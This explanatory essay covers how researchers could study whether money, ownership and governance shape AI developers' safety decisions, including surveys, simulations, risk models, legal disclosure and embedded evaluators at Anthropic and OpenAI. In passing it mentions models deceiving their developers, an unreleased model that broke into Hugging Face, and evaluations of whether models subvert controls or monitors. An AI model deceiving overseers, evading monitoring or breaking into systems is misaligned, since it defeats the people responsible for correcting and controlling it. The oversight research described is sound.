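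Anonymity makes repeated surveys harder to interpret. Suppose 30 of 100 employees say they would be afraid to object to a release. Over the next year, 20 of those 30 resign, and the company replaces them with people who are not afraid. The next survey finds 10 who are afraid, although nobody has changed their mind. An outside body could give each person a private code and follow individuals over time without revealing them to the employer.

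A survey can show cause if a company changes some teams before others. For example, a developer that planned to have its safety teams report to the board could choose half of them at random and move those six months early. A large developer has dozens of teams to compare, and both groups would have the same founders and investors and be exposed to the same news. The survey would still measure only what staff think, so researchers would also need to check whether teams with better survey results delayed more models with unresolved dangers.

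Interviews can reveal why people gave the answers they did in a questionnaire. Barkett and colleagues suggest collecting the public accounts of safety researchers who left developers between 2024 and 2026, and placing them on the same timeline as framework revisions and competitive events. They would treat agreement between independent accounts as support for drift. But accounts from former colleagues who talk to each other and read each other's statements aren't fully independent. Interviewers should also speak to people who stayed and people who left for ordinary reasons, and should ask what happened at particular meetings before asking for opinions.

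An ethnographer watches meetings, often for months. That could reveal things nobody would think to mention in an interview, such as a habit of scheduling the safety review after the marketing team has announced a launch date. People may behave better while someone is watching, though, and one researcher can usually observe only one company at a time. Ethnography is therefore best at suggesting how money or authority influences a decision, and other methods have to test whether it does so at other companies.

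### Role-played and simulated decisions

Researchers can't randomly assign companies to new owners, but they can randomly vary what people are told about a company. They could give experienced staff the same set of test results and ask whether to release the model. Half the participants would read that the company had enough cash for two years, and the other half that it had enough for three months. If the second group chose release more often, the information about cash would have caused the difference, because nothing else differed systematically between the groups.

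An experiment needs about 93 participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in releases from 50% to 70%. If teams role-play a board meeting and decide together, each team counts as one observation, so the study needs many more people. Participants also don't risk their savings or anyone's safety, and some will guess what the researchers hope to find. The experiment can show that a shortage of cash can change people's judgement, but not that it affected any real release.

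Language models can play the roles more cheaply. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six developers, four types of funder, a regulator, a news outlet and 51 groups of customers over 40 months. The plans for the developers, funders and regulator came from language models in some runs and from fixed rules in others.

Under the rules, venture capital firms favour developers that are small but growing quickly, and won't fund the one open-source developer. Corporate investors score a developer by multiplying its market share by a factor for press coverage and by one minus its incident risk. With neutral coverage, a developer with 40% of the market and an incident risk of 0.2 scores 0.32, while a developer with 10% of the market and no incident risk scores 0.10. Governments and foundations share a formula that rewards growth and few incidents,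 but their instructions differ when language models play them. The government funder is told to prioritise safety and avoid concentration, and the foundation is told to support long-term research and, often, underdogs.

Dave and colleagues used a simulation to vary how much developers could learn about the benchmarks, the standard tests that rank their models. Keeping the tests private brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks and moved them further apart on three. The experiment did not test whether the type of funder matters. Dave and colleagues describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, and researchers could adapt it to generate hypotheses about funders, for instance by removing the venture capital firms and rerunning the same scenarios.

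The answers would depend heavily on assumptions. In the simulation, a developer that raises safety spending from 10% to 30% of its budget cuts its monthly chance of an incident from 17% to 11%, other things being equal, because the formula assumes that spending reduces risk by that amount. The simulated funders can't see how developers divide their budgets. They also get no votes or board seats for their money, so the simulation leaves out control rights, one of the main ways an investor could influence safety.

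Simulating developers with language models raises further problems. The instructions for two of the simulated developers describe them as public benefit corporations. Giving that description to a different developer would show how the language model portrays a benefit corporation, and it may have learned that portrayal from the companies' publicity. Repeated runs can also give different results. Dave and colleagues simulated an open-source developer suddenly catching up with its rivals, and in one run four of the five others raised the share of their spending that went to research and development. In three reruns, the changes in that share ranged from a fall of eight percentage points to a rise of four.

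### Risk models that include managers

Engineers estimate the risk of a rare accident by breaking it into steps and estimating the probability of each. Traditional models of this kind cover pumps and valves but leave out the people who decide how often to inspect them. *The SAM Framework* (Murphy and Paté-Cornell, 1996) extended the method to include these people. SAM stands for system, action and management.

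The National Academies' *Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis* illustrates it with a ship that loses power and runs aground. The analyst begins with the physical system, estimating the chances that the engine fails, that the crew can't control the drifting ship, that it hits the bottom and that oil escapes. The next step is to ask how maintenance and the crew's skill alter those chances. The analyst then asks how budgets, deadlines and hiring affect the maintenance and the skill. In simplified form,

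P(accident) = Σ P(accident | action) × P(action | management),

where the sum covers every action that people might take.

The same calculation works for a developer that may or may not run monitoring during a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmful escape has a 2% chance without monitoring and a 0.1% chance with it. Suppose also that managers leave monitoring off 40% of the time when computing is scarce and 10% of the time when it is plentiful. The risk is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 0.1%, or 0.86%, when computing is scarce, and 0.29% when it is plentiful. Scarcity roughly triples the risk, but only because of the assumed 40% and 10%, so those two percentages are worth measuring. The calculation can't prove that scarcity makes managers leave monitoring off.

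Murphy and Paté-Cornell offer three models of how a person chooses an action: calculating the best option, choosing with limited information and attention, or following a rule. A fourth model covers whether the person succeeds in carrying out the intention. The remedy depends on which model applies, since a bonus for safe releases might influence a manager who calculates but do little for one who follows a checklist.

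Paté-Cornell and Murphy (1996), in *Human and management factors in probabilistic risk analysis*, reviewed three applications: the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, the heat shield of the space shuttle, and anaesthesia. They noticed that informal rewards mattered, as did the shortcuts people take when resources are tight. But the numbers linking management to accidents were coarse and came mostly from expert opinion. If the experts already believe that a trust makes a developer safer, a model built on their estimates will give the same result.

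Such models can still be useful. *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle* divided the shuttle's surface into zones and estimated, for each, the chance that a tile would come off, that its neighbours would follow, that heat would burn through and that a vital system would fail. Stanford Magazine's *Diagnosing the Shuttle Disaster* (2003) reports that NASA managers did special testing on some zones after Elisabeth Paté-Cornell's 1990 study. But a risk model covers only the routes to disaster that its makers include. The 1990 study covered the tiles, and Columbia was lost in 2003 after foam hit a carbon panel on the edge of its wing.

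Several groups have applied this style of analysis to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) borrows methods from nuclear power and aerospace to trace how a model's properties could lead to harm in society. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) favours Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities and can represent a catastrophe that has never happened. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the chain from hazard to harm often starts with something the model can do. SAM would start the chain earlier, with the budget or deadline that led somebody to skip a safeguard.

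The National Academies also criticise a popular rule that human error causes 80% of accidents and technical failure 20%. An analyst who looks far enough back can trace almost any failure to a human decision, and the proportions vary between systems. A claim that governance causes some fixed share of AI risk would have the same weakness.

### What researchers could do first

The table ranks the designs within each level of access, with the most useful first.

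| Access needed | Designs in order of usefulness | Data to collect first |
|---|---|---|
| Public data | Framework revisions; tracing decisions through court records; before-and-after studies; simulated funders | Archived frameworks, trial exhibits and release dates |
| A company's cooperation | Reporting lines changed for some teams first, with repeated surveys; role-played decisions with staff; interviews and observation; SAM models | Dates when testing began and ended, and which teams objected |
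| Legal powers | Tracing disputed releases through complete records; comparing testing times with funding deadlines; SAM models with real incident rates | Board minutes, unredacted contracts and full incident logs |

The framework study should come first because the texts are already available and the result could contradict either side. Simulated funders should come last among the public designs because their results depend heavily on the programmers' assumptions. If a company cooperates, the best design is to change reporting lines in stages, because only this design randomly assigns a real feature of an organisation. A company that already intends to make the change would lose little by choosing the order at random.

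Some questions can be answered only by an investigator with legal powers, because the evidence is confidential. Such an investigator could compare the revenue targets that Anthropic blacked out in its funding contracts with the company's testing records, to see whether tests became shorter as a deadline approached. If they did, the investigator could check whether tests also became shorter before similar dates that didn't affect funding.

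## Who can study a developer from inside, and who pays?

No law requires Anthropic to publish the records that would show whether a funding deadline shortened its tests. Most laws that open a company's files exist to protect investors, litigants or charities, so outsiders can learn a good deal about a developer's money and much less about its safety decisions.

### What the law opens to outsiders

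A company listed in the United States publishes accounts every quarter, files its most important contracts, and explains each year how it pays its top executives. A researcher could learn from these documents whether the chief executive's bonus depends on revenue, on safety or on neither. Directors and senior executives must also report most trades in the company's shares within two business days, so anyone can check whether they sold before bad news about a model came out. But companies have to disclose only what would matter to a reasonable investor, and the shortening of a safety test rarely would. Alphabet doesn't have to report Google DeepMind's safety spending separately, and OpenAI filed its prospectus confidentially.

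Court cases, such as Musk's against OpenAI, are useful for explaining a single decision, because witnesses testify under oath and each side can demand the other's messages. But lawyers choose the questions, so a trial won't reveal the size of a testing budget unless one side expects the figure to help its case. Judges can also seal trade secrets.

OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California requires the company to meet regularly with the state and give it timely information. The attorney general could therefore keep asking questions after the negotiation, such as how many people work for the Foundation's safety committee and what they cost, but the state doesn't have to publish the answers.

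California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to describe the internal governance behind their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The descriptions could show who is responsible for a safeguard, but the incident reports will help researchers less. Loss of control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury, although some cases of a model deceiving its developer also count. The state's public summaries, which start in 2027, will not name companies, so researchers cannot use them to compare a developer controlled by a nonprofit with one controlled by ordinary shareholders.

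In the European Union, developers of the most capable models report serious incidents to the Commission, which can also demand documents. Companies that sign the code of practice promise to give the people responsible for systemic risk enough staff, money and computing power. Under the code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. The Commission therefore has grounds to ask about budgets and safety climate. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, which gives a few researchers legal access to the model but not to the organisation that developed it.

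Only employees can answer some questions. The Californian law forbids developers to punish safety staff for telling the authorities, or certain people inside the company, about a specific and substantial danger. It doesn't protect an engineer who gives the same information to an academic. An employee who believes that a company misled investors, for instance about who can pause a release, can go to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In cases with penalties above $1 million, the commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects. Whistleblowers can explain why managers overruled a particular objection, but they can't show how often this happens.

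Researchers with no legal right of access can still use financial and regulatory records. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists about detecting a loss of control over AI from open sources. The paper rates budgets, procurement records and regulatory filings as easy to monitor but of only medium value. These ratings are meant for any institution that runs AI agents, including AI developers.

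### METR's access to Anthropic

Companies can also let researchers in voluntarily. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's September 2026 promise to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the access would go to METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, six METR employees have company equipment, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in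 advance, and it decides which passages fall into them.

METR had less freedom in an earlier review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single internal document. Anthropic could have blocked the whole review, but it redacted nothing.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks examining how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal data on training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Anthropic redacted a great deal of the study.

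The terms of that study let Anthropic redact anything that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers where the redactions mattered, but readers had to trust its judgement. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports McCandlish's defence that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern for anyone who fears a race. But the same defence could be used to withhold figures that are merely embarrassing, and only METR is in a position to tell the difference.

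### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman made a similar promise in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, all to work on alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest team, six people who will spend four months investigating whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls. They will also study whether tests can provoke such subversion, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and expects to test the company's monitors later. Goodfire, which studies what goes on inside models, will mainly advise OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026)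 thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

The fourth organisation is a nonprofit laboratory, Transluce. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the arrangement in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will review how well OpenAI's tests catch deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused.

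OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication. According to Apollo Research, OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so under these terms Transluce could not have warned the public about it.

Transluce itself says its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors could ask to speak to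 people OpenAI had not approved in advance.

### Models or decisions?

None of OpenAI's four agreements is about pay, budgets or the board. METR's study of Anthropic came closer, because it used figures on headcount and computing, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. But METR collected this information to estimate the pace of progress, not to find out who decides how Anthropic divides its computing between safety and new models.

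Even so, the access produced one finding about the organisation. In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR could also read the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. Brinsa adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Comparing the private and public versions of a document shows how a company describes itself when the wording matters, and requires no access to a model.

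OpenAI's rule on publishing what employees say is a bigger obstacle to this kind of research than its limits on data. Apollo Research may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. An evaluator can check a finding about a model by repeating the test, but if an engineer mentions that the team skipped a test because the launch date was fixed, there may be no other evidence. Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement.

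The agreements could still change how OpenAI governs itself. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and can take disputes there directly. The committee's part-time members would then have a source of information that doesn't depend on the chief executive.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for also examining the organisation, for instance whether monitoring covers every use and how managers respond to an alarm. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions. An evaluator could check this by recording which decision was pending when each serious finding arrived and whether the developer then changed it.

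Such records would be most useful if several companies provided them at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. If METR also asked all four next time who inside the company can stop a model, the answers would help fill one of the largest gaps in the comparison between developers.

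### An audit of the whole company

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed a much broader arrangement, in which independent auditors would examine a developer's governance as well as its software and hardware. They would have access to governance records, staff interviews and figures on how the company allocates computing power. A researcher would need the same material to find out whether a shortage of money or computing power had influenced a decision.

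*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes grading audits by how much confidence they justify. At the first of four AI Assurance Levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly vouch for a particular system. The paper describes this level as the best existing practice and recommends it as a minimum for all frontier developers. The second level, its near-term goal for the leading companies, requires access to more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a fuller assessment of risks across the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

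METR's access to Anthropic is probably close to the second level, but its published work there has covered only a few questions. OpenAI's agreements look closer to the first level.

Governance and safety culture change more slowly than software, so auditors would review them in depth periodically and after a major release or serious incident. Automated checks would cover whatever changes daily. The examples of events that trigger a review don't include a reorganisation, so if a developer broke up a safety team between reviews, the auditors might learn about it from the news. The board would receive the full report, but the public might get only a summary.

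The paper's many co-writers include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work and influence if companies adopted its proposal. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, and it also includes checks on auditors, who would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. A separate body, modelled on the one that supervises American financial auditors, could withdraw their accreditation.

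### Where the researchers' money comes from

Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. Accenture, one of its evaluators, also has a partnership to bring Claude to large businesses, which gives it a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Goodfire is also a company, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

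METR relies on donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. However, the companies it assesses give it large amounts of free computing, and they could make its research more expensive by withdrawing it. METR also receives income from a grant from Britain's AI Security Institute and a contract with the European AI Office. Governments have interests in the industry too, because they compete for AI investment and buy AI products, although they don't hold shares as a founder does.

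Donors' shares are harder to trace. METR's list of supporters includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. The list ends with "many others", and METR's confidentiality rules cover funding (METR, 2026). A donor who holds shares in a developer has a conflict of interest even if they care far more about safety than about profit, as Tallinn's long record of giving suggests he does. If a foundation holds $10 billion of a developer's shares and pays $2 million for a study that lowers their price by 1%, it loses another $100 million on the shares.

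Conflicts of interest among the funders of this research are likely to grow. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away shares worth about $110 billion at the offer price. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake was worth roughly $190 billion at February's price, and the foundation has promised to spend some of its money on AI resilience. Either could fund more research on developers than all current funders combined, but both would lose money if the research scared investors.

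Gyges thinks METR's ties to Anthropic are already too close for it to act as a check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. A financial auditor with such ties might have to withdraw. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. METR later questioned Anthropic's warning threshold in public, but this is only weak evidence against Gyges's view, because METR endorsed the company's more important conclusion that the risk was low.

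### What sponsorship does to findings

Researchers in other fields have measured how much a sponsor matters. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) compared 106 reviews. Of the reviews by people with ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking was harmless, compared with 13% of the others. The industry may have chosen scientists who already agreed with it rather than influenced their conclusions, but readers would have been misled in either case.

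The effect is smaller in medicine. Lundh and colleagues (2017), in *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, found that studies paid for by the manufacturer were 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion as independent ones. If half of independent studies favoured a drug, about two-thirds of sponsored ones would. The sponsored studies were no worse in design by the usual measures, so the bias must often come from something else, such as the choice of what to compare the drug with.

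In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) argue that large technology companies gain influence by funding universities, much as tobacco companies did by funding scientists, and that this affects which questions AI researchers ask. From the 1950s on, tobacco companies paid respectable scientists, often to study other causes of disease. These scientists could be entirely honest and still draw attention away from cigarettes.

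The comparison is unfair in one respect, because tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, while AI developers warn about theirs. But a developer can take the danger seriously and still prefer research on its models to research on its shareholders. The topics of OpenAI's four agreements are consistent with that preference, but also with the simpler explanation that these four organisations are experts on models.

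### Using insiders without depending on them

Avoiding contact with developers would create a different bias. Employees know which meetings matter and which documents nobody reads, while an outsider with independent funding may spend a year studying the wrong committee. Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". The practical question is whether researchers can use that knowledge without letting the company influence their results.

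Disclosing a conflict of interest is the cheapest safeguard and probably the weakest. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which advisers helped people guess the value of a jar of coins and earned more if the guesses were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough.

Pre-registration, in which researchers publish their questions and methods before seeing the data, has a better record. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large, publicly funded American trials on heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published afterwards, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop. Registration would also let readers see which of an embedded evaluator's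 planned questions the final report left unanswered, so they could ask the developer about them.

Under pooled funding, a company does not directly pay the person who judges it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). For a randomly selected group of factories, auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so payment may account for only part of the improvement.

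Industry money can go into such a pool. Carmakers and the American government have jointly funded the Health Effects Institute since 1980, and in 2000 it confirmed a disputed study linking fine-particle pollution to early deaths, although this finding went against the carmakers' interests. Bollinger and colleagues go further and regard sustained funding from outside the industry as the most valuable single step towards independent monitoring.

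Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including with funding. With public funding, evaluators would not depend on developers for their pay, but a developer could still end their access unless the law gave them a right to stay.
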